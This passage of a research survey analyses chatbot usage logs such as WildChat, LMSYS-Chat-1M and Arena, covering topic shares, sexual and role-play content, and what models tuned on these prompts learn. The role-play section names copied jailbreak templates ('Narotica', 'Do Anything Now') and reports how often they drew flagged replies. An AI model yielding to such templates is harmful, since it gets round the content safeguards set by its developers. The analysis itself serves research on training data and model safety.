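Conversations in both logs are short, averaging 2.5 turns in WildChat and 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. About 41% of WildChat conversations go beyond one turn, and 3.7% go beyond ten. WildChat's user messages are much longer, averaging 296 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The standard deviation in WildChat is 1,609 tokens, so a minority of very long messages must pull the average up. These are probably pasted documents and reused templates.

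### From a million prompts to a percentage

A million conversations are too many to read, so researchers sort them by machine. Zheng and colleagues derived their categories from the data. They took 100,000 random English conversations, extracted the users' messages, and dropped those shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536. They then converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, as Kirk and colleagues did for PRISM.

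Next they grouped the embeddings with an algorithm called k-means, which looks for k centers that minimize

Σ ‖eᵢ − c(i)‖², summed over all messages i

where eᵢ is the embedding of message i and c(i) is the center nearest to it. The algorithm starts with provisional centers, assigns each message to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its messages, and repeats until little changes. Zheng and colleagues set k to 20. For each of the 20 clusters, they gave GPT-4 the 100 messages closest to the center and asked it to summarize their common topic. A topic's share is then the number of messages in its cluster divided by the total.

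Five of the 20 clusters concerned coding and software, three contained unsafe requests, and the rest covered subjects such as general knowledge, business and help with writing. Zheng and colleagues write that the majority of questions relate to coding and software. Coding is the leading subject, but "majority" may be a loose description, because those five clusters would have to be, on average, more than twice the size of the average cluster to hold more than half the messages.

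Each step in this procedure affects the result. The length limit removes greetings as well as long pasted programs and documents. K-means puts every message into some cluster, however poorly it fits, whereas Kirk and colleagues' method could leave prompts ungrouped. GPT-4 labeled each cluster from only the messages nearest its center, so the label may describe messages at the edge badly. With 50 clusters instead of 20, some of the coding clusters would probably have split and others might have appeared.

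The alternative is to fix the list of categories first and have a classifier assign each prompt to one. Zhao and colleagues did this for the opening prompts of 1,000 sampled WildChat conversations, using a small model trained to copy GPT-4's classifications. In the English conversations, 61.9% of these prompts fell under "assisting or creative writing," 13.6% under analysis and explaining decisions, 6.7% under coding, 6.3% under factual information and 6.1% under mathematics.

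A fixed list of categories allows comparisons between datasets and between years, but classifier errors tend to inflate rare categories. Suppose coding makes up 4% of a log, and the classifier finds 90% of the coding prompts but also mislabels 2% of everything else as coding. The measured share will be 5.5% (3.6% plus 1.9%). If the true share were 40%, the same error rates would give 37.2%.

The list may also omit what some people do. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examines conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to find locally common uses that OpenAI's global list of 24 categories doesn't distinguish. Coursework has no category in OpenAI's list, but it was about as common as paid work in those countries.

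Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?* summarizes a Washington Post analysis in which Jeremy B. Merrill and Rachel Lerman categorized a random sample of 458 WildChat queries by hand. They put 21% under creative writing and role-play, 18% under homework help, 17% under search and other inquiries, 15% under work or business, and 7% under coding. With a sample this small, the 95% margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points for coding and about 3.5 for homework help.

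The hand count and the classifier give similar figures for coding, at 7% and 6.7%. They differ on writing, at 21% and 62%, probably mostly because their categories differ. The journalists' categories put a student's request for an essay on *Macbeth* under homework and a request to polish a business email under work, while the classifier labels both as writing. Someone planning a prompt mix could conclude that WildChat is mainly fiction if they saw only the 62% figure, or miss how many of the homework and work requests ask for prose if they saw only the hand count.

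### Messages, conversations and people

Even with perfect labels, a topic's share depends on what one counts. Let person u send n(u) messages, and let q(u) be the fraction of them that concern coding. Coding's share of all messages is

Σ n(u) · q(u) / Σ n(u)

whereas the average share per person, with U people in total, is

Σ q(u) / U

Suppose 99 people each send ten messages, one of which is about code, and a single programmer sends 1,000, all about code. Coding makes up 55% of all messages but 11% of the average person's messages, and everyone asked about code at least once. If a developer builds a prompt pool by sampling messages at random, about 55% of it will be about code.

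Counting conversations instead of turns can reverse the order of two topics. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) covers 37,845 conversations with Australian IP addresses from WildChat-4.8M, a larger release that runs to July 2025. Translation made up 9.1% of these conversations and tutoring 5.9%. But translation conversations averaged 1.35 turns and tutoring conversations 3.13, so tutoring accounted for about 50% more turns in total.

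Product design also affects these counts. In its June 2026 Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) reports that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges. The median session that produced one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a single human prompt. Counting messages would therefore give a typical blog post written in chat 13 times the weight of one written in Claude Code.

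Repeated templates cause a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues tracked seven jailbreak prompts, texts written to get around a model's restrictions, which many WildChat users had copied from the internet. The most frequent, "Narotica," appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, while "Do Anything Now" appeared 2,337 times and came from 531. Which of the two is more common therefore depends on whether we count appearances or users. Together the seven templates appear 9,845 times, so a pool drawn at random from the log would contain many near-copies of them.

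Both logs count users by IP address, which doesn't identify people reliably. Everyone in an office may look like one user, while someone whose connection changes can look like several. Zhao and colleagues noticed addresses changing mid-conversation. A cap on each user's contributions, like the 200-prompt limit OpenAI applied to user IDs for InstructGPT, is therefore much less precise here.

A few very active users could also distort trends over time. In the Australian conversations, the share of topics that OpenAI calls self-expression (chitchat, personal reflection, games and role-play) stayed mostly below 10% through 2023 and 2024, then rose to 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June. Ma and colleagues suggest that people may have broadened their use as they became familiar with chatbots. The rise could also reflect automated traffic, because greetings and chitchat averaged only 1.05 turns,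 meaning nearly all of those exchanges ended after one message. Persian and Yoruba also made up 11.3% and 3.1% of the Australian conversations, far above either language's share of the country's population. Counting the separate addresses behind each of these figures would help show whether a few heavy users or automated traffic produced them.

### The logs beside the companies' own figures

Companies that run chatbots can sample far more conversations than any free website collects. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified messages sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A model assigned each sampled message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the messages, so they checked the classifier against human judgments on public conversations from WildChat.

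OpenAI has continued this work in a series called Signals. Each month, it classifies 100,000 messages from users who give their age as 18 or over, merges the 24 topics into seven groups, and adds a little random noise to the results so that they reveal almost nothing about any one message. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses. Multimedia, such as making or analyzing images, had grown to 7.8% of messages.

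Anthropic's June 2026 report classifies each Claude conversation by its main output. The figures cover ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for office tasks, but not Claude Code.

In the table, "advice" means OpenAI's practical guidance category, which includes tutoring, how-to questions, creative ideas and health. For the other studies, it means the nearest equivalent category.

| Data | Period | Unit | Coding | Writing | Advice | Information |
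|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, by Zheng and colleagues | Apr–Aug 2023 | English messages | Largest subject (5 of 20 clusters) | – | – | – |
| WildChat, by Zhao and colleagues | Apr 2023–May 2024 | English opening prompts | 6.7% | 61.9% | 13.6% (analysis, explaining decisions) | 6.3% |
| WildChat, hand count told by Willison | 2023–24 | Queries | 7% | 21% (creative writing and role-play only) | – | 17% |
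| WildChat in Australia, by Ma and colleagues | Apr 2023–Jul 2025 | Conversations | 6.1% | 33.2% | 14.7% | 20.2% |
| ChatGPT, by Chatterji and colleagues | May 2024–Jun 2025 | Messages | 4.2% | 28.1% | 28.3% | 21.3% |
| ChatGPT Signals, as used by Ma and colleagues | 2026 release | Messages | Under 9% (all technical help) | 28.1% | 28.8% | A little under 20% |
| Claude chat and Cowork, by Anthropic | Spring 2026 | Conversations, by output | About 17% (code and technical work) | About 33% (all written documents) | 11% | 17% (explanations) |

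The fairest comparison in the table is between Ma and colleagues' Australian conversations and the Signals data, because both use OpenAI's list of topics. Practical guidance is about half as common in the log as in the Signals data, writing is five percentage points more common, and self-expression is more than twice as common (16.7% against 7.5%). Users in the log asked the model to carry out a task in 74.8% of cases, against 39.8% in the Signals data, and asked for information or advice far less often.

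Still, this compares conversations from one country with messages from around the world. Comparing conversations with messages probably exaggerates the gap in guidance, since tutoring, health and brainstorming conversations have about three turns each. If guidance conversations averaged three turns and all conversations averaged two, guidance would make up 22% of the log's messages instead of 14.7%, which would close about half the gap.

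In all five countries for which Ma and colleagues classified WildChat conversations, the share related to work was higher than the 37.3% in Signals. It was 61.1% for Australia. In samples of 8,000 conversations from each of the other countries, it was 40.9% for the United Kingdom, 51.0% for the United States, 53.0% for Canada and 83.8% for China. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since Ma and colleagues describe academic activity as work, while OpenAI's classifier covers "work/employment." Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes public datasets as skewed toward "more casual use," but WildChat doesn't look especially casual next to ChatGPT's consumer plans. It might look casual next to the business accounts and coding tools that Signals leaves out.

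WildChat's share of coding conversations is fairly close to ChatGPT's, and Claude is the outlier among the products. The Decoder reports that coding made up 35% of Claude use in February 2026, based on a million conversations from Claude's website and Anthropic's API, which programmers use to connect their own software to the model. That is twice the share in Anthropic's June report, but the June figure leaves out the API and counts only conversations whose main output was code or technical work. It might therefore miss a conversation in which a user asked why a program crashed, because the main output could be classed as an "explanation".

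OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly use a language other than English are now over half of ChatGPT's active users. Other languages make up 47% of turns in WildChat but only 22% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. After English, the most common languages on ChatGPT are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, whereas WildChat's are Chinese and Russian, and Spanish makes up less than 3% of its turns. A developer who used WildChat to represent ChatGPT's non-English users would therefore get roughly the right amount of non-English text, but it would come largely from speakers of languages that are less common on ChatGPT.

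### Why a product's own users are also a selected group

A company's own traffic is the natural standard for judging a prompt pool if the model will serve only the people who already use it, in the same ways. For any wider purpose, that traffic is skewed, because people choose which products to use, and companies choose what to offer and what to count.

Some usage is left out before anyone classifies a message. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and warns that it therefore "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases." A programmer who moves from ChatGPT to Codex drops out of the data, even if they ask for more code than before. So Chatterji and colleagues' 4.2% is a poor estimate of how much coding people do with OpenAI's models.

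Claude's users skew the opposite way, toward technical work. An Anthropic survey of about 9,700 of them found that roughly 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of American workers. Respondents chose to answer, and Anthropic excluded people who rarely used Claude, but computer and mathematical work makes up a similar share of Claude's use. Transport, food preparation and construction workers are underrepresented in both the survey and the usage data, so even a prompt pool that matched Claude's traffic perfectly would contain few of their requests.

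The people using a product can also change within months. PPC Land, covering Anthropic's March 2026 report, notes that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude's website while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic (2026) collected the later sample from February 5 to 12, when students in several countries were on vacation and a Super Bowl advertisement had just brought in many new users. The share of coursework fell by 12 percentage points in countries where schools were on break and by 5 points where they were in session, so school breaks explain only part of the drop.

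What people ask also varies over shorter cycles. Anthropic found in its June report that personal use made up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A prompt pool collected in one week can therefore be skewed in ways that a full year of the same traffic would not be.

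People's requests also depend on what the product can do. OpenAI links the recent rise in multimedia requests to the release of a new image model in April 2026. It also found that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first month. The free websites behind the open logs have many one-time visitors, so they may record mostly beginners' requests, even if their visitors match ChatGPT's users in age, country and occupation.

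The first people to adopt a product may differ from those who come later. Chatterji and colleagues report that ChatGPT's early users were disproportionately male, that this gap has since narrowed dramatically, and that growth has been faster in lower-income countries. Giving more weight to prompts from groups that an old log underrepresents would not correct for changes in what the same people ask. The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from about half in June 2024 to 73% a year later, and more than two-thirds of the growth in those messages came from changes within groups of people who had signed up at the same time. Reweighting the 2024 users to match the 2025 population would have missed most of that growth.

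## How much of the open logs is role-play or sexual content, and what do models tuned on it learn?

The open logs contain far more sexual content than OpenAI and Anthropic report for their own products. By most counts, it makes up 3% to 7% of LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. All games and role-play together make up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages, and romantic or sexual role-play makes up less than 0.1% of Claude conversations. What a model learns from these prompts depends heavily on the answers paired with them. The tuning experiments on the logs changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of role-play.

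### What the filters and hand counts found

Zheng and colleagues ran every message in LMSYS-Chat-1M through OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that flags sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm. It flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations (5.4%), including 33,968 (3.4%) with a sexual flag. The true numbers are probably higher, because Zheng and colleagues found many harmful messages that the tool had missed. They built a small test mostly out of such messages, and a newer version of the tool scored only 0.36 on it, where 1 is perfect.

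For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues counted user turns instead of conversations and used two detectors. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of user turns as toxic, and Detoxify, an open-source classifier, flagged 8.12%. At least one detector flagged 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%. The researchers checked by hand examples of turns that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each tool missed many toxic turns.

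The overlap between the two tools' flags gives a rough estimate of the true share of toxic turns, including those both tools missed. If every flag is correct and the tools catch toxic turns independently, the share is 8.12% × 6.05% / 3.73%, or about 13%. It is higher if both tools tend to miss the same turns, and lower if some flags are wrong. Toxicity also includes insults and threats, but 88.5% of the user turns that OpenAI's tool flagged were sexual, or about 5.4% of all user turns.

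The same tool flagged almost nothing in datasets whose writers were given instructions. It flagged 0.53% of user turns in OpenAssistant and a share that rounds to zero in Dolly, a set of prompts and answers written by experts. It flagged 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share.

The Washington Post's analysis of WildChat found that about 7% of conversations were attempts to get sexual content, according to VICE. This is close to the moderation tool's figure. The 21% in the newspaper's hand count, reported by Willison, combines role-play with poems, scripts and fan fiction, so it doesn't give a separate share for role-play or sexual role-play.

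Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, separated the tasks more finely. They took 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, no more than one per IP address, and removed any that shared their first 20 characters with another. GPT-4 assigned each conversation to one or more of 21 tasks, with separate categories for stories, role-play and jailbreaking. Explanation was the most common task in this sample, and story generation came fifth. In another sample of 1,000 conversations, without the IP limit or deduplication, story generation came first, which they attribute to a small number of heavy users.

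Sexual content was still fairly common even when each address contributed only one conversation. Among the sensitive topics that GPT-4 labeled, it was less common than hobbies and habits (8.7% of conversations) and more common than healthcare (4.1%). It appeared most often in stories, role-play and jailbreak attempts.

### The companies' own products

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT classified 0.4% of messages as games or role-play and 1.9% as relationships and personal reflection, according to a summary by the United Nations University. Writing is a separate category, so a request for a romantic short story presumably counts as writing.

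Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) began with about 4.5 million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans. It found that 2.9% were "affective," meaning the person was seeking advice, coaching, counseling, companionship, or romantic or sexual role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

These figures leave out much of what the WildChat counts include. Anthropic first removed conversations whose main purpose was to create content, including fiction, and then dropped any role-play with fewer than four user messages. According to the *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), Anthropic decided to exclude content creation after testing its categories on WildChat, where such requests made up a large share of the sample. An explicit story written on request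 could therefore count as sexual in WildChat but would not appear in Anthropic's figures.

The four-message minimum probably lowers the figure further. Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit content in its usage policy and trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play. Users whose requests Claude declines may leave after one or two messages, which makes their conversations too short to count.

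### Half the tokens, but what share of the conversations?

The highest figure comes from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to hundreds of models through a single service. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found that role-play made up about 52% of the tokens processed there by open-weight models, which anyone can download. For open-weight models developed in China, the share was about 33%. Open-weight models handled roughly a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, so role-play on them made up about a sixth of the total.

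The authors, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, did not read any prompts. They relied on labels that a Google classifier had given to about 0.25% of traffic, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The classifier processed at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. The role-play label covers role-playing games, adult content and creative dialogue, so the 52% does not measure sexual content.

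Counting tokens also gives long conversations much more weight. To continue a conversation, an application normally sends the model the whole history again with each new message. If each exchange adds *a* tokens, a conversation of N exchanges uses

a + 2a + … + Na = a · N(N + 1)/2

tokens in total. A conversation with 20 exchanges therefore uses 210 times as many tokens as a single exchange, although it contains only 20 times as many messages.

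Suppose 1% of conversations are role-plays of 20 exchanges and the rest are single questions. Role-play then makes up 17% of messages and 68% of tokens. Under the same assumptions, role-play could account for 52% of tokens with 0.5% of conversations. OpenRouter's other traffic isn't made up of single short questions, and programming requests there often exceed 20,000 tokens, so role-play's real share of conversations is probably well above 0.5%. Still, the 52% of tokens can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's 0.4% of messages.

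| Data | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, by Zheng and colleagues | Conversations with any message flagged as sexual | 3.4% |
| WildChat, by Zhao and colleagues | User turns flagged by OpenAI's tool, mostly sexual | 6.05% |
| WildChat, as reported by VICE | Conversations seeking sexual content | 7% |
| WildChat, as reported by Willison | Queries for creative writing or role-play | 21% |
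| ChatGPT, as reported by UNU | Messages involving games or role-play | 0.4% |
| Claude, by Anthropic | Conversations with romantic or sexual role-play, excluding written fiction | Under 0.1% |
| OpenRouter, by Aubakirova and colleagues | Tokens on open-weight models labeled role-play or adult | About 52% |

### Why the logs contain so much more

Differences in definitions and units explain part of the gap, but the chat sites probably also attracted more people who wanted this content. Neither WildChat nor the LMSYS site required an account, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that anonymity may draw people who would avoid such subjects on a site that requires registration. They also note that links to WildChat were shared on several Reddit forums, which may have brought in many people with the same interests.

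Some users may have come because other products had turned them away. Mireshghallah and colleagues note that OpenAI could ban someone who asked ChatGPT for prohibited content, whereas WildChat sent requests to OpenAI's models on its users' behalf. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the popularity of open-weight models for role-play partly to their looser content filters. In their data, the share of OpenRouter's role-play tokens handled by closed models (those available only through their developers' services or resellers) fell from about 70% in May 2025 to about 42% late that year. Existing users may have switched to open-weight models, or new customers may have preferred them. OpenRouter did not track whether the same people switched.

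In LMSYS-Chat-1M, users sent a flagged message in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B but in only 3.2% of those with the smaller Vicuna-13B. Both models were free on the same website, so easy access can't explain the difference. Vicuna-33B accounts for 3% of the log's conversations but at least 18% of its sexual ones. A few people repeating the same prompts could have caused this, since Zheng and colleagues did not remove duplicates from these counts. Such repetition occurred in WildChat, where people who used the most common jailbreak template used it about 18 times each on average. Anthropic's sample, by contrast, contained at most 1.15 conversations per user in any of its affective categories, so heavy users had little effect on its figures.

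A developer who wants a prompt pool closer to ordinary use can therefore remove much of the excess story-writing by limiting each user's contribution and dropping near-copies. The pool will still reflect who chose to visit the site, and as the *Trust No Bot* sample shows, a good deal of sexual content will remain in WildChat.

### Refusals, compliant answers and new answers

Training on the same sexual request can teach a model to refuse it, to fulfill it or to do something else entirely. When a developer uses the logged answers for supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate whatever the original chatbot did. If a fraction f of the logged answers to a prompt comply and the rest refuse, and p is the tuned model's probability of complying, the average loss is

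−f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = f. A model with enough capacity and data would therefore comply as often as the chatbot in the log did.

WildChat contains both kinds of answer to nearly the same prompts. Zhao and colleagues measured how often each of seven jailbreak templates produced a flagged reply. The rate was 62% for "Narotica," the most common template, 71% for the most successful and 16% for "Do Anything Now." The average across all 9,845 appearances of the templates was about 52%. These rates only approximate f, because the unflagged replies may include mild stories as well as refusals.

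The date of a conversation also affects what a model learns from it. In April and May 2023, the detectors flagged WildChat's replies more often than its users' messages. The share of flagged replies fell sharply after June, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update to OpenAI's models on June 27. Training on the logged replies from May would therefore produce a more permissive model than training on those from September, even if users had made the same requests.

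Which chatbot replies makes a similar difference. Zheng and colleagues gave several models the same 50 jailbreak conversations. OpenAI's tool flagged 16% of replies from Llama-2-13B-chat, an open model from Meta with safety training, compared with 34% from GPT-4, 66% from Vicuna-13B and 74% from Alpaca-13B, another early open model. The two Vicuna models handled about 52% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so most of the logged answers to its sexual prompts are probably compliant.

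In preference training, developers usually keep only the prompts and generate new answers for raters to compare. The raters, rather than the original chatbot's answers, then determine which kind of answer the model learns to give. A majority among raters also shifts the model more than the same majority among logged answers would. If raters preferred a compliant answer 62% of the time, β were 0.1 and the starting model were equally likely to comply or refuse, the optimal policy under the preference-training objective would comply about 99% of the time. Fine-tuning on logged answers with the same 62–38 split would produce a model that complies 62% of the time.

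Zheng and colleagues also showed that toxic prompts, including sexual and violent ones, can train a content moderator if the answers explain each message's label instead of replying to its request. They selected the 1,000 most strongly flagged messages in each of five categories, added 1,000 normal ones, and had GPT-4 write the explanations. They then fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on these explanations and 3,000 ShareGPT conversations. The model's score on their test of messages that the older moderation tool had missed rose from 0.35 to 0.65, close to GPT-4's 0.71.

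### Models tuned on the logs

Both log papers also tested ordinary fine-tuning on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, now an old and very weak model. Zheng and colleagues trained one copy on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and another on 39,000 conversations that users had voted for, all with open models. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to a range of tasks from 1 to 10, the first copy scored 6.03, the second 5.86 and the untuned model 3.95. Zheng and colleagues attribute the second copy's lower score to the open models' weaker answers, but the two sets also contained different prompts and different amounts of text. Neither paper varied the share of role-play or sexual content in these tests.

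Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on WildChat conversations collected up to July 16, 2023, to make WildLlama. Most of that period came before OpenAI's June update, so the training data included many compliant answers to sexual requests. WildLlama scored 6.35 on MT-Bench, slightly above the 6.13 of a Vicuna model of the same size trained on ShareGPT with the same settings. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, WildLlama won 31% of the time and Vicuna won 20%, and the rest were ties.

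WildLlama did especially well on role-play and coding, and less well on extracting information from a text. One would expect strength in role-play from a log with so much fiction. But coding made up only about 7% of WildChat's English prompts, so a task's share of the training data is a poor guide to the model's score on it. WildChat also differs from ShareGPT in having longer prompts, more languages and answers from different versions of OpenAI's models. MT-Bench measures how well a model plays a role, so its scores can't show whether WildLlama also became more explicit or more willing to write sexual content.

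The causal evidence on role-play data is therefore thin. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that developers have met the demand for role-play by fine-tuning on dialogue and training models to keep their characters consistent. Usage figures show that people choose these models, but the reason could be the training, the price or the lack of filters.

### Chai's companion chatbots

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with bots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, ran a better-controlled experiment. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels and other literature. They had found that ordinary conversation data made the model bland.

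They then trained a reward model on users' behavior instead of asking raters to compare answers. A reply counted as good if the user continued the conversation, did not press the button for a new reply, or both. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score. The chatbot's parameters did not change. Choosing among four candidates can raise a given reply's probability at most fourfold, which limits how far the method can shift the chatbot's behavior.

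Irvine and colleagues assigned new users to four groups, one for each of the three reward models and one with no reward model, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows each change relative to the group with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
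| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users without a reward model were still active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would bring that to 13%. The reward that lengthened conversations the most was the worst of the three at bringing people back, so two measures of engagement on the same app can favor different replies. All the groups used the same chatbot and app, so the differences most likely come from how the app chose replies. They show the effect of changing the reward while keeping the source of the prompts the same, not the effect of changing the prompt mix.

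Another of Chai's tests comes closer to a comparison of tuning data. Irvine and colleagues replaced their literature-tuned GPT-J with Pygmalion, a version of GPT-J that a hobbyist community had tuned for dialogue with characters. Without any reward model, conversations were 16.4% longer with Pygmalion. Adding the reward model increased the gain to 54.3%, compared with 36.9% for Chai's own version with the same reward model. Both versions started from GPT-J, so pretraining can't explain the difference, but the two teams may have used different training settings as well as different data. The longer conversations could also reflect either more convincing characters or more explicit replies, and length alone can't show which.

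## What do people ask on arena sites, and what does training on those prompts do?

An arena is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Each vote gives a developer a prompt and a preference comparison from the same person. The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, run by the research group LMSYS. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

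Visitors to the site ask about code several times as often as ChatGPT's users do, and they often repeat questions that earlier models got wrong. In one experiment, training on more arena data made a model much better at answering arena prompts, at least as judged by another model. It is unclear how much of that gain came from the prompts, because the answers in the training data changed along with them.

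### Languages and tasks

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1.8 million "battles" (two answers and a vote) from April 2023 to January 2025. Over that period, English fell from over 80% of prompts to nearly 50%. Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 8.8% a year later and 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, then fell to 6.2% by January 2025.

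The figures for English seem to come from the highest and lowest months. The change from the first month to the last is smaller, with other languages growing from 23.9% to 43.5%. The later months also have less data, because the public datasets end in August 2024 and after that Singh and colleagues had only battles involving models from Cohere, where many of them work. This shouldn't distort the language shares much, since the site chooses which models answer, but it makes each month's figure noisier. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* supports the overall trend. Slightly more than half of the prompts it covers, from April to July 2025, were in English, and the rest were in over 100 other languages.

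LMArena also published the share of prompts in each of its categories, based on the first vote in each session:

| Category | Share of prompts, mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37.3% |
| Coding | 25.8% |
| Instruction following | 21.0% |
| Multi-turn | 17.8% |
| Long query | 13.5% |
| Creative writing | 11.7% |
| Mathematics | 6.9% |

The shares add up to 134% because one prompt can belong to several categories. Coding's 25.8% share is about six times its share of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's 2025 study and four times its share of WildChat's English prompts. LMArena counts any conversation that involves code, not just those about programming, but this probably explains only part of such a large difference.

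The measured share of hard prompts has risen. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) scored a million prompts by how many difficulty criteria they met, and about 20% met at least six. By mid-2025 the share was 37.3%, but LMArena had changed the model that sorts prompts into categories.

LMArena's accuracy figures for the two classifiers give a rough idea of how much this matters. Recall is the fraction of truly hard prompts that a classifier finds, and precision is the fraction of its "hard" labels that are correct. If the true share is s, the measured share is

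s · recall / precision

For hard prompts, recall divided by precision is 0.487/0.772 = 0.63 for the old classifier and 0.599/0.791 = 0.76 for the new one. Switching classifiers would therefore raise a measured share of 20% to about 24% even if the prompts stayed the same, so most of the rise to 37.3% is probably real. For instruction following, the ratios are 1.57 and 0.79, so the new classifier applies the label about half as often. LMArena attributes most of the recent drop in that category to the switch.

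The mix shifted again in 2026. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles in March and started counting those votes in May. Prompts from these chats tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and instruction following. They also include earlier turns of conversation, so a model wrote part of the prompt, and Arena found that voters favored models from the same company as that model.

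### Repeated questions and missing ones

Arena visitors often repeat their own and each other's prompts. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that the site sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates eliminated 20.14% of the prompts on average and 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, and 9% had an exact or very close match.

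Some of these duplicates may come from the way Cohere received the data. When two of its models were paired in a battle, both got the same prompt, and in early 2025 Cohere was testing extra models on the site. But the site's operators also found many repeats in their own analysis of 355,575 battles from May to December 2024, *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, which uses a looser definition of similarity. About 75% of each day's prompts resembled nothing from any previous day. Variations on "hi" made up 2.1% of the data. Other repeats came from users who put the same question to several pairs of models in one day, and from test questions such as how many r's are in "strawberry." That question was especially popular in the week of August 8, 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o.

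Arena removes excess duplicates before it calculates rankings or publishes data. A developer who collects prompts from the requests Arena sends to the developer's models would have to do the same. Otherwise, about 2,000 of every 100,000 prompts would be greetings.

Other requests are missing or rare. The site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, about 2,000 English words, so users can't paste in a long contract or a large program. Many of the long programming requests on OpenRouter wouldn't fit. Singh and colleagues also say the users lean toward developers, which they think may lead to too many puzzles and mathematics problems. As an example of uneven topics, they cite a sample of 33,000 arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The category shares are better evidence of skew than this example, which is weak because an ordinary sample of the public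 might not ask about Chaucer either.

### An experiment with three mixes

Developers who enter models in the arena receive its prompts because the site sends each prompt to the models that will answer it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the arena's data this way and Google 19.2%. To find out how useful such data might be, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere's Command family on three mixes of training data.

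The training data combined samples from arena battles with Cohere's own collection of fine-tuning data, which covers instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the mix. Each run used about 166,000 examples (about 1,300 steps of 128 examples), so every added arena example replaced one from Cohere's collection.

Singh and colleagues then tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that the arena's operators had selected from the site. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. They also ran MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge.

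| Arena share | Arena examples | Other examples | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 166,000 | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 50,000 | 116,000 | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 116,000 | 50,000 | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled. The first 30 percentage points of arena data added 19.2 points to the win rate, and the next 40 added 7.2. With 500 test prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 2 points, so random variation in the choice of prompts can't plausibly explain the first gain. The second gain is less certain, especially because there was only one training run per mix.

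On MMLU, the model with 30% arena data did worst, and the model with 70% nearly matched the one with none. If arena data harmed general knowledge, the largest share would probably do the most harm, so the dip at 30% looks more like ordinary variation between training runs. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the arena and don't generalize. But MMLU mostly tests facts that a model learns in pretraining, so neither kind of fine-tuning data would be likely to affect scores much. Testing the models on everyday requests from another source, such as WildChat, would have been a much better way to check whether the gains carry over.

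### Prompts, answers and the judge

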